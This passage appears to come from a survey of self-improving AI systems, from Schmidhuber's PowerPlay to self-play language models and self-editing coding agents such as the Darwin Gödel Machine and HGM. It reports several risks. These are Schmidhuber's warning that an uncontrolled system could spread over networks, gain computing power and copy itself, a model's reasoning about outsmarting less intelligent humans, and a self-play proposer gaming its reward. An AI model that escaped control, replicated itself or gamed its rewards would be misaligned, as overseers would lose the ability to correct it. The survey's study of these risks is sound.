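Here $L(s)$ is the size of the solver $s$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks, and $\alpha$ weights time against size. The term $t'_s(T)$ is the time the solver takes on task $T$, or a maximum $t_{max}$ if it fails. The reward $r(T)$ counts only if the solver succeeds, and for a newly invented task it should exceed $t_{max}$. The system accepts a change if it lowers the cost over all tasks so far, including the new one, by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$.

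Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $t_{max} = 100$ and every reward is 120. The old solver has size 50, solves task A in 40 steps and task B in 60, and fails the new task C, so its cost is 50 − 80 − 60 + 100 = 10. A changed solver of size 52 still solves A in 40 steps and solves C in 20, but no longer solves B. Its cost is 52 − 80 + 100 − 100 = −28, so the system accepts it if $\epsilon$ is below 38. A solver of size 54 that kept A and B and solved C in 90 steps would have a cost of −116, but the system takes whichever of the two it finds first.

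Replacing one skill with another lowers the cost only if the new task runs faster or the solver shrinks, and neither can continue forever. If the system keeps accepting changes, the number of tasks it can solve must therefore grow in the long run, although it may lose any particular task. Users can protect the tasks they care about by giving them larger rewards.

The probabilistic variants require a weaker demonstration. One estimates costs from a limited number of trials in the real world, which works only if trials are repeatable. Another accepts a change once the system has shown that the probability of forgetting any old solution is below a threshold. Small risks add up over many changes. If each change independently has a 1% chance of causing forgetting, the probability that 100 changes cause none is about 37%.

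### Where PowerPlay drops the Gödel machine's demands

Each relaxation happens at an identifiable step of the algorithm:

| What the Gödel machine needs | Step where PowerPlay drops it | What PowerPlay uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function for the rest of the machine's life | Inventing the task | A checking procedure for each task |
| Freedom to rewrite any software | Changing the solver | Changes to the solver only |
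| Axioms about the environment | Demonstrating correctness | Recorded inputs, a simulation or repeated trials |
| A formal proof | Demonstrating correctness | Usually a run of the old and new solvers |
| A comparison with searching for longer | Accepting the pair | The first pair that passes |

PowerPlay probably saves the most work by dropping the comparison with further search, since that comparison was the hardest part of the proof in the lever example. It also gives up any claim that its changes are globally optimal.

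Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay to a procedure from Gödel's work, in which one repeatedly extends a set of axioms with a truth that was unprovable from them. Each addition makes new theorems provable and keeps the old ones. PowerPlay extends a solver in a similar way, although its new tasks may interest no one.

### Self-delimiting neural networks

The system can identify the tasks a change affects only if it tracks which parts of the solver each task uses. In an ordinary neural network, nearly every connection contributes to every answer. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012) describes networks in which most connections can stay unused during a task.

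A neuron in such a network is either on or off. In one version, the neurons form small groups, and only the neuron with the strongest input in each group can switch on. Signals spread only from neurons that are on, and the computation ends when a special halt neuron switches on. The software records each connection that carries a signal and keeps a list of the tasks that have used it. After a test, the software resets only the parts of the network that were active, so resetting takes no more computation than the test did.

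Self-delimiting neural networks are named after self-delimiting programs, which determine their own length as they run. A connection needs a weight only when a signal first reaches it, so the network's behaviour determines how many weights it has. Universal search can therefore treat the weights as a program. Because the search favours short, fast programs, it is also less likely to produce a network that memorises its examples with more weights than it needs.

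### The experiments of 2012

*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested two solvers. One was an ordinary neural network that labelled the points of a square 0 or 1. Each candidate task was a string of bits. The string "0" was the task of simplifying the network by shrinking its weights. A string starting with 1 picked out a point, and the network had to flip that point's label while keeping the labels of all the points already on the list. Because "0" is only one bit long, it received about half of the search time.

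At first the network separated the two labels with a nearly straight line. After a few tasks it could no longer fit new points this way, and the boundary became more and more curved. The researchers compare this to the developmental stages of a child. But each new label was the opposite of the network's current answer, so there was no correct boundary to discover. The experiment shows that simple tasks came before complicated ones, but it doesn't measure whether the network became better at anything outside its own list of tasks.

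The other solver was a self-delimiting network with 20 groups of four neurons and 1,120 connections. It steered a simulated eye, a window of 81 by 81 pixels, over a photograph of Lugano. The network received 25 brightness values, sampled more finely at the centre of the window than at the edge. Its outputs moved the window up, down, left or right by 1 to 81 pixels.

A candidate task began with a set of random numbers as an extra input. If the network could not halt on this input within part of the time available, the search changed between one and fifteen weights at random until it did. The state of three internal neurons when the network halted became the target, which the network had to reproduce from then on. Success therefore meant halting on an input where the network had previously kept running, without changing its old results.

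The network learned 340 tasks in 8 hours on a standard PC. Of these, 67 were new action sequences of up to 27 steps, and the other 273 were compressions. Each compression reduced either the size of the weights or the total number of times that old tasks used connections, without increasing the other. As the run continued, old skills tended to need fewer steps and fewer eye movements. Some became slower for a while, but savings on other tasks made up for this.

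### Reuse and modularity

A typical task used about 600 of the 1,120 connections, but the search changed only 2.9 weights on average to add a new skill. The network therefore reused most of what it had already learned. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the small number of changes to PowerPlay's preference for pairs it can check quickly. A simpler reason is that random changes to many weights are more likely to break an old skill, so they would fail the test even if retesting took no time.

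The network also became more modular, meaning that the sets of connections used by different tasks overlapped less. After 227 tasks, 50 of them action sequences, every action sequence still used the same 110 connections from the inputs, but fewer of the other connections were shared so widely. The researchers expect this to speed up later searches because a change affects fewer old tasks.

The saving may have been modest in this network. If each task uses 600 of the 1,120 connections and a change affects about three connections picked at random, roughly nine tasks in ten need retesting. The search could do much better only by favouring connections that fewer tasks use. The researchers say the degree of separation depends on the network's settings and its environment.

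All the detailed figures come from one run, though the researchers report consistent results over many others. They did not give the network any tasks from outside, so the experiment can't show whether play made it better at useful work. They left testing that hypothesis for later. A comparison with a network that learned random tasks, or with one that never compressed its solutions, would have helped show which parts of the method mattered.

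### Will the tasks ever become interesting?

One objection is that PowerPlay could invent trivial tasks forever by giving each one an unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber replies that a real solver has limited storage, so the system must eventually shorten old solutions and reuse code across tasks. He expects this to begin well before the storage is full, since reusing code is often the fastest way to learn a new skill.

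This addresses the worry that tasks will stay easy for the solver, but a difficult task isn't necessarily worthwhile. The square could fill up with thousands of arbitrary labels, each harder to fit in than the last, without the network learning anything useful. Schmidhuber also expects that inventing new tasks without forgetting old ones will get harder over time. A solver with little spare capacity might spend most of its time on candidates that fail.

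PowerPlay is also greedy. It takes the first pair that passes, even if a slightly longer search would have found a skill that opened up many others. A long series of easy tasks can keep the system from hard ones, at least for a time. Schmidhuber's earlier theory described an agent that chooses experiments to maximize the total learning progress it expects in the future. The ideal version of that agent is far too slow to run, and practical versions can fail when the world is changing. He presents PowerPlay as a compromise and predicts that it will soon run out of easy tasks.

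### Do invented tasks help with outside ones?

Schmidhuber suggests two ways to use PowerPlay on tasks chosen by a user. The user can insert them into the sequence of invented tasks, which also steers the tasks that follow. Or the user can copy the solver and train the copy on a chosen task without requiring it to keep its old skills. Schmidhuber offers no theorem about when the invented tasks help with the user's, and he admits that they won't help with some and may even slow down the search.

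In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI coding agents control of a body on a simulated island with platforms to climb, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, had instructions to be curious but no task. They spent 30 hours building towers, drawing patterns and inventing games. The model's weights stayed the same, but the agents kept notes in text files.

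The researchers then gave these agents four tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes. The experienced agents did better on three tasks. For example, they placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the agents without notes. The two groups had similar results on the fourth task, building the tallest tower.

To confirm that the notes mattered, the researchers deleted one agent's notes on making extra blocks by throwing the rock, and the number of towers it built fell from six to two. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent's towers became taller.

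This supports the hypothesis that play can help with later tasks, at least in the same world. It is only indirect evidence for PowerPlay, because Cloos and colleagues used a model that had already learned a great deal, and the agents did not have to pass any test before writing a note. Replaying recorded skills would have shown whether an agent could still do what it had done before, but would not have exposed a mistaken conclusion that something was impossible.

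### How far PowerPlay modifies itself

The outer loop of the basic version is fixed, but a solver that is a general-purpose computer may contain its own learning methods and improve them.

Schmidhuber describes several ways to use earlier successes to improve the search. New candidates can read and reuse the code of earlier ones. The system can raise the probabilities of programs that resemble those that worked. It can also have the solver search for the next task and the changed solver to go with it, as if this search were a task set from outside. A better solver might then find better changes, which would be recursive self-improvement. The acceptance test could stay fixed and still reject bad suggestions.

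The 2012 experiments didn't go this far. The eye-steering network changed through random mutations, and nothing it learned altered the mutation rule. The network could speed up the search only indirectly, by solving old tasks faster so that retesting them took less time.

Schmidhuber ends his paper by warning against running a general version of PowerPlay in an uncontrolled setting, such as a network of computers on the internet, where it might control physical devices and acquire more computing power. Unlike a conventional computer virus, such a system would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, and its only aim would be to increase its problem-solving ability. Pursuing that aim could conflict with what people want or harm the system itself.

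The acceptance test does not protect against this, because it checks only whether skills are new and whether old ones remain. Copying the system to another computer would count as a valid new task. If the test involves trials in the real world, a candidate may do damage before it is rejected.

### Language models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming puzzles that the models invented themselves. They trace the idea of self-play partly to Schmidhuber's work. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Each task is based on a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number, the input 3 and the output 6. The model may have to work out the output, find an input that gives the output, or write the program from several examples.

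The system runs each proposed program in Python to see whether it works, blocks certain risky software packages and repeats the run to check that the output is the same. It then has the model try the task several times. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail, and otherwise receives 1 minus the success rate. Its reward is 0.875 if one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.125 if seven do. The formula therefore gives the largest reward for the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

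A model with 7 billion weights, starting from a single example (a program that returns its input unchanged), raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. That is 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained on tasks supplied by people. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all the invented tasks were about code. This is much better evidence than the 2012 experiments provided that training on invented tasks can improve performance on outside ones. However, "zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

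Most of the benefit seems to come from solving the tasks. In a test with a related model, training it only to solve tasks raised the average from 39.8 to 45.4, and also training it to propose them added another 1.4 points.

Python serves a similar purpose to PowerPlay's checking procedure, but the system has no step for deciding whether to keep a change to the model. Each round of training alters the weights, and the next round starts from the result. The system stores old tasks as examples for the proposer and sometimes uses them to fill out a training batch, but it never requires the updated model to solve them. After training, one of the models dropped from 73.2 to 71.3 on a standard coding benchmark, while its overall average rose.

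Zhao and colleagues also found worrying passages in one model's reasoning, including one about outsmarting less intelligent humans. They conclude that such systems still need human oversight, even if people no longer have to write the tasks.

### Who checks the tasks

Some invented tasks have no program that can check the answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) can take its reward from verification or from a model of people's preferences. *SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to writing, planning and summarising, and uses written grading rules. One rule checks only whether a task relates to its source document. Written rules cover far more tasks than Python checks can, but a grader may approve an answer or a task that a person would reject.

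Even a perfect check of the answers can't guarantee that a task is worth learning. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that a proposer with enough freedom can earn its maximum reward whatever the solver does. For instance, if its reward is highest when the solver succeeds 20% of the time, it can ask the solver to guess a random number from 1 to 5. Banning randomness doesn't help, because a task can calculate an unpredictable number from the text of the solver's answer. The paper suggests limiting the self-play so that the proposer never learns its best strategy.

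*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods for language models generally reward a problem based only on how often the solver solves it, and that the quality of the problems falls and learning soon levels off. This resembles the objection about PowerPlay's trivial tasks, since both systems reward what is new or difficult for the solver without measuring whether it is useful.

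### Whether anyone tests for forgetting

Researchers have measured forgetting in language models, though often outside systems that invent their own tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) retested a software agent on tasks it had not seen for at least 150 training steps. Its average reward on them had fallen by about ten points, and the share it solved in all four attempts from about 0.87 to 0.70. This decline was not visible in the usual training score, which covered only current tasks. Part of the loss came from badly formatted or unfinished answers, so the agent may have kept more of its knowledge than one would infer from the scores.

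Keeping earlier versions makes it possible to undo such losses. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model whose performance rose and then collapsed as it trained on its own output. When the researchers resumed training from the best saved version, 81% of its first attempts were correct after 20 more steps, compared with none when they resumed from the collapsed version.

PowerPlay's strict rule would be hard to apply to these models. A training step usually changes a large share of the weights, and almost every task depends on them, so lists of affected tasks would save little retesting. The models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has 10,000 old tasks and fails each by chance 0.1% of the time. Even if it has forgotten nothing, it will pass them all only about once in 22,000 attempts. A rule like Variant II's, or one of the probabilistic variants,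 would be more realistic.

Another approach is to reduce forgetting during training. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than training it to imitate given answers, which is encouraging for systems such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can largely preserve its abilities by continuing to train on text it generates itself, if it is large enough to hold both old and new knowledge. Most of its experiments used very small models and a single new task.

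*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to PowerPlay, because the model itself proposes the tasks it practises to preserve its skills. This reduced forgetting, but with a fixed amount of training data the model also gained less on new tasks. The system doesn't check whether a proposed task is new or whether the model can already do it, and practising a task doesn't guarantee that the model can still solve it afterwards.

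## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep what scores well

The best-known self-editing coding agents of 2025 and 2026 rewrite their scaffolds and leave the model's weights unchanged. A scaffold is the code around a language model, including the prompts, tools and control flow that turn the model into an agent. It is easier to change safely than the weights, because a training step can disturb almost everything the model knows. With a scaffold, a designer can edit one tool, leave the rest alone and restore the old file if the edit fails.

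Language models also shortened the search for changes. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier self-modifying systems had to search vast spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights. A 1,000-character patch is 8,000 bits long, so universal search with its simplest prior would need more than $2^{8000}$ steps to reach it, unless a much shorter program could write it. A model trained on a lot of code can propose such a patch on its first attempt. In the main experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half of the new agents still worked well enough to edit code.

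When a benchmark score replaces the proof, most of the cost moves from finding a change to testing it. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) report in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that producing one self-edit cost 12 cents, while testing the resulting agent on 50 tasks cost 6 dollars.

### Two forerunners

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way of scoring it, the improver asks a language model for better versions. STOP then applies the improver to its own source code:

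$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds and $L$ is the language model. The score $\hat{u}$ measures how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to ordinary tasks. STOP thus relies on the assumption that a program good at improving other code will also be good at improving itself. According to Fu and colleagues, the improvers it produced used known search strategies such as genetic algorithms. When the researchers replaced the scoring function's source code with an English description, substantial improvements became rarer.

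The agent in *Gödel Agent* (2024) changes its own logic, without a separate improver, to pursue a goal its designers state in general terms. Despite the name, it doesn't prove anything about its changes. The paper warns that an agent's code may become too complicated for the agent to understand, which would stop it from improving itself further. How complicated the code would have to be is an open question.

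### How the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a new agent

Zhang and colleagues deliberately started the Darwin Gödel Machine with a simple agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting files. The second tool handled only whole files, so changing one line with it meant rewriting the entire file.

New agents come about as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
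2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It also sees the parent's attempted solution and the benchmark's hidden tests. It suggests one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes the benchmark.
5. If the child compiles and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its score.

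The chance that the system picks an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try it next. Even an agent that solves only 20% gets 0.05 if it has no children. The system therefore favours strong agents that it hasn't explored much, but it can return to almost any branch. (It excludes only agents with a perfect score.)

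The researchers used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to resolve a problem reported in a real Python project and may need to edit several files. Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages, mostly solved in a single file. Testing every agent on every task would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. On SWE-bench, each agent first tried 10 tasks, which showed whether it still worked. Working agents tried another 50. An agent that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive then tried 140 more.

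### What 80 edits achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% at the start. The gap between 38.0% and 30.7% suggests that search scores can overstate an agent's ability, because the top scorer among many agents often owes part of its score to chance.

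The successful edits left the model itself unchanged and were the sort a programmer might have suggested. They let the agent view particular lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. Later versions tried a task several times, took their earlier attempts into account and used a model to pick the best solution.

Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but had descendants that beat all their predecessors. A rule of keeping only improvements would have ended the lineage at either point.

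### What self-editing and the archive contribute

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
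| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system, but the gains tapered off early. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. This suggests that the edited agents were also better editors, but one run on SWE-bench is not enough to tell how reliable the difference is.

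The archive seems to matter even more, because the version without one hardly improved. But that version also had no acceptance test on its score, so it had to continue from its newest working agent, however badly that agent performed. Part of the archive's benefit is the ability to go back, which the success-story algorithm achieved by undoing changes. The version that always picks the best agent as the parent is a fairer test of whether weaker parents are worth exploring. It kept its archive and still finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

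On Polyglot, the full system solved five more of the 50 tasks than the version with the fixed editor and four more than the one that always picks the best agent. The version without an archive finished with the same score it started with, 12 tasks behind the full system. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system is fairly consistent there. The researchers give no such figures for the reduced versions.

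The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Runs with the fixed editor or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The comparison matches runs by number of iterations rather than budget, so it doesn't show how much further a fixed editor would get with the extra $12,000.

### Whether the improvements carry over

An edit that helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or only on SWE-bench, would be of little use. To test whether the gains carried over to other models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model in the best SWE-bench agent without evolving the agent further. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the initial agent solved 19.0% with the same model. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the evolved agent scored 33.0% and the initial agent 23.0%.

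The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, showed much smaller gains over the first agent when both ran on other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 32.0% and the evolved one 33.3%; with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they scored 35.6% and 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality too, but each gain is about three tasks out of 225. The edits may have helped o3-mini with problems that the Claude models didn't have.

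Transfer between benchmarks was better. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%. Better file editing helps with almost any programming task, so it makes sense that some of these changes carry over from one benchmark to the other.

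### What the agent cannot change

The model's weights, the benchmark, the rule for picking parents and the upkeep of the archive stay fixed. The diagnosis by o1, a step that *Hyperagents* calls handcrafted, also stays fixed. The prompt for that step includes some design decisions, such as instructions not to propose fixes for one particular project and not to use loops that might run forever.

These fixed parts limit what the agent can achieve. With better tools, an agent can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet more effectively, but it can't make the model understand a program that is too hard for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future versions retrain their own models or change the exploration rules.

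They also assume that an agent which solves more coding tasks will be better at editing itself, because self-editing is a coding task. This is plausible for an agent that can barely edit a file, but less obvious for a later one. The later agent's next improvement may depend more on a good idea than on clean code, and that idea comes from the fixed diagnosis rather than from the agent.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

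The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, appeared in April 2025, a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which SICA tests its agents on benchmarks and chooses the best one to do the editing. Within that agent, one sub-agent studies the archive and proposes an improvement, and a second writes the code, which is then checked independently. SICA can therefore edit the code that generates its proposals, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine generates them with a fixed procedure.

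*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that its agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, while the time per problem fell slightly. Much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs.

SICA had trouble generating changes that were new, feasible and interesting. Its runs also depended heavily on their first few ideas, and a poor start could hold back everything that followed. Continuing from the best agent makes this worse, because the system then rarely returns to a branch that started slowly. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always picks the best agent has a lower score, which supports this explanation, but doesn't test SICA directly because the two systems differ in other ways.

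### Rating an agent by its descendants

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). They found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so HGM rates an agent by its clade, which in biology means an ancestor and all its descendants. The machine is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the idea in his work on evolution. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, HGM leaves the language model unchanged and modifies the agent's architecture and control logic, according to The Decoder.

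Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solved 4 and 5. Agent B solved 9, and its children solved 11 and 13. A scored higher than B, but A's clade solved 21 of 60 tasks and B's clade solved 33, so HGM would usually pick B as the next parent.

It does not always pick the clade with the best record, because a record of a few tasks may be misleading. It draws a random number for each agent $a$ from the distribution

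$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1 + n_s^C(a)),\; \kappa(1 + n_f^C(a))\big)$$

and edits the agent with the highest draw. Here $n_s^C(a)$ and $n_f^C(a)$ are the numbers of tasks that the clade of $a$ has solved and failed, and $\kappa$ controls how much the draws vary. With few results the draws vary widely, so an untested clade gets a chance. As results accumulate, they settle near the clade's success rate. With $\kappa = 1$, the draws average about 35% for A and 55% for B.

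HGM also decides after each task whether to run another test or create another agent, rather than testing every agent on the same set of tasks. It creates one when $N^{\alpha}$ is at least the number of agents in the tree, where $N$ counts the task attempts so far and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a tree of 10 agents grows after 47 attempts and a tree of 20 after 148. HGM may test an unpromising agent only a few times before turning to others.

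### How close this comes to a Gödel machine

The KAUST researchers call the true value of this rating clade metaproductivity. They prove that knowing this value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, given certain assumptions about how coding agents develop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* calls these assumptions reasonable.

There is a real resemblance. The Gödel machine's target theorem compares a rewrite with continuing unchanged, and it counts everything the machine would find later in either case. A perfect rating by descendants would also look past the next change to what comes after it. Comparing the two designs suggests what has to be true for them to make the same decisions:

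- Only the agent at the end of the search matters. A Gödel machine earns reward throughout its life, and a rewrite that takes too long to pay off is a mistake. For a development project whose users receive only the finished agent, this assumption is fair.
- The search can return to any earlier agent. A Gödel machine has one life, but a coding agent is a folder of files, and its designers can restore any version. This holds as long as the agent stays in its sandbox.
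- The benchmark measures what the users want. A Gödel machine takes its utility function as given, so it has the same weakness in principle. But a few hundred programming tasks are a much narrower goal than the reward from a whole environment.
- The rating is exact. This never holds, because the search would have to produce the descendants before it could know how good they are.

The theorem therefore assumes that the hardest part of the problem, knowing what future rewrites will be worth, is already solved. The Gödel machine needs its proof searcher because it lacks that knowledge. The theorem also covers only an exact rating, so it doesn't show how good the decisions are when the rating is an estimate.

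HGM's estimate has known weaknesses. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, point out that a newly created agent has no results in its clade. Its average draw is 50% whatever the edit was, so the rule can't distinguish a careful patch from a careless one until testing begins. Fu and colleagues object that HGM assigns tasks at random, so an agent that happens to get easy ones looks better than it is. The search also delivers only one agent, while the rating pools the results of a whole clade, so ten failed descendants can give an ancestor a low rating even if the eleventh was excellent. HGM can still pick that eleventh descendant directly.

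The Decoder reports that HGM matched or exceeded agents designed by people while using much less computing power. With the model Qwen3-Coder-30B on the full Polyglot benchmark, Fu and colleagues list 25.1% for SICA, 27.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30.5% for HGM, all from a starting score of 20.0%. HGM's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about eight tasks out of 225. A score near 30% has a standard error of about three points here, so the lead is only weak evidence that rating agents by their descendants helps. It doesn't support the comparison with the Gödel machine, since any decent search rule might have produced the same result.

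### Learning from more than one failure

In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM, an edit starts from one agent's failure on one task. That failure may come from a general weakness in the agent or from something unusual about the task. The archive contains hundreds of other attempts, but these systems use them only to choose parents.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's rule for choosing parents and adds two ways of making edits. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two different tasks and looks for a pattern, such as never running the tests before finishing. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. If the other agent succeeded, the difference may show what was missing. The agent has to work the idea into its own code rather than copy the other agent's.

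They gave their machine and HGM the same starting agent, the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 41 (68.3%), HGM 44 (73.3%) and the new machine 47 (78.3%). On a Polyglot subset of about the same size, the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM 77.9% and the new machine 93.2%.

The Polyglot gap is large, about nine tasks, but another result is a reason for caution. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between branches, the score fell to 74.6%, below HGM's 77.9%, even though this version could still make edits by comparing tasks, which HGM does not do. Either comparing tasks is harmful on its own, which seems unlikely, or scores vary by several points from run to run. The researchers acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

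The Polyglot agents also attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The new machine's agent scored 26.7%, up from the starting agent's 16.7%, while HGM's agent scored 13.3%. This counts against HGM's rating as a measure of general promise, because a clade that did well on Polyglot produced an agent that was no better than the starting agent on the harder benchmark.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents share experience more directly. The system picks two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from their closest rivals. Each parent receives the other's past edits, along with a failed attempt, the log and the test result. Each then uses this common pool to produce a child. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a useful tool invented on one branch stays there, so the other branches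 have to invent it again.

They report a rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. But partway through, they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of this rise comes from the new model. Separating the two effects would require the starting agent's score with Sonnet 4.5. A better comparison is with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that switched models at the same stage and produced the same number of agents, and reached 56.7%.

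Weng and colleagues say that they tested the final agents on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but a score of 56.7% is impossible if an agent tries each task once, because 283 solved tasks give 56.6% and 284 give 56.8%. Solving 34 out of 60 tasks would give 56.7%, but no number of solved tasks out of 60 gives the other score, 71.0%. The two scores may come from different sets of tasks, or one may be an average of several attempts.

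### Judging an edit before testing it

If testing an edit costs 50 times as much as writing it, it makes sense to test fewer edits. Fu and colleagues have a language model judge each new agent before testing it. The model reads the complete source code of two agents and picks the one that looks better, without seeing the benchmark. Each new agent goes through up to ten comparisons with strong earlier agents, at about four cents per comparison.

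A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the wins and losses into a ranking. It assigns every agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ so that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ is close to

$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

The search chooses parents using this ranking and the test scores, and it can start editing a promising agent before that agent's tests finish.

With o3-mini and Zhang and colleagues' starting agent, the best agent scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. A search without the judge reached 29.8%. The main run cost at most about $150. The $22,000 figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine is not comparable because it is for SWE-bench. Sixty tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot.

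The judge was most useful on Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks carried out in a computer terminal. The agent with the highest score during the search solved 28.1% of the tasks in repeated full tests, no better than the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge chose had scored slightly lower during the search but solved 36.7%. The judge had detected from the code alone that the search's top-scoring agent had its main improvement, a routine for checking its own work, switched off by default.

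This brings back something of the Gödel machine, since the judge reasons about a program's behaviour without running it. It offers an opinion and not a proof, however, and the final decision still rests on tests. The judge in the best runs was also a stronger model than the one doing the tasks, so the system was not improving entirely by its own efforts. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes a step further and lets the reviewer evolve along with the agent.)

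Darzi and colleagues use a linear formula to predict an edit's value. Each run first makes 96 practice edits and tests the resulting agents on 16 tasks. It then fits the formula to these results, using the parent agent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. In each of the next 24 steps, the system writes eight possible edits and tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

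They compared this with HGM's selection rule, giving both the same number of evaluations. They ran every method twelve times in each setting and took the final scores from tasks not used in the search. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, the formula led to a score of 87.0% and HGM's rule to 85.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Most of the evaluations also went into the practice edits, though a longer search could spread these over more steps.

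### Why the scores cannot be compared

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists the Darwin Gödel Machine's score of 50.0% and the group-evolving agents' 71.0% in the same table, but comparing them means little.

| System | Model doing the tasks | Tasks for the final score | Start | Best agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, random subset | 17.0% | 53.0% | *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* |
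| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Group-evolving agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified, reportedly all 500 | 20.0% | 71.0% | Weng and colleagues |
| HGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% | Liu and colleagues |
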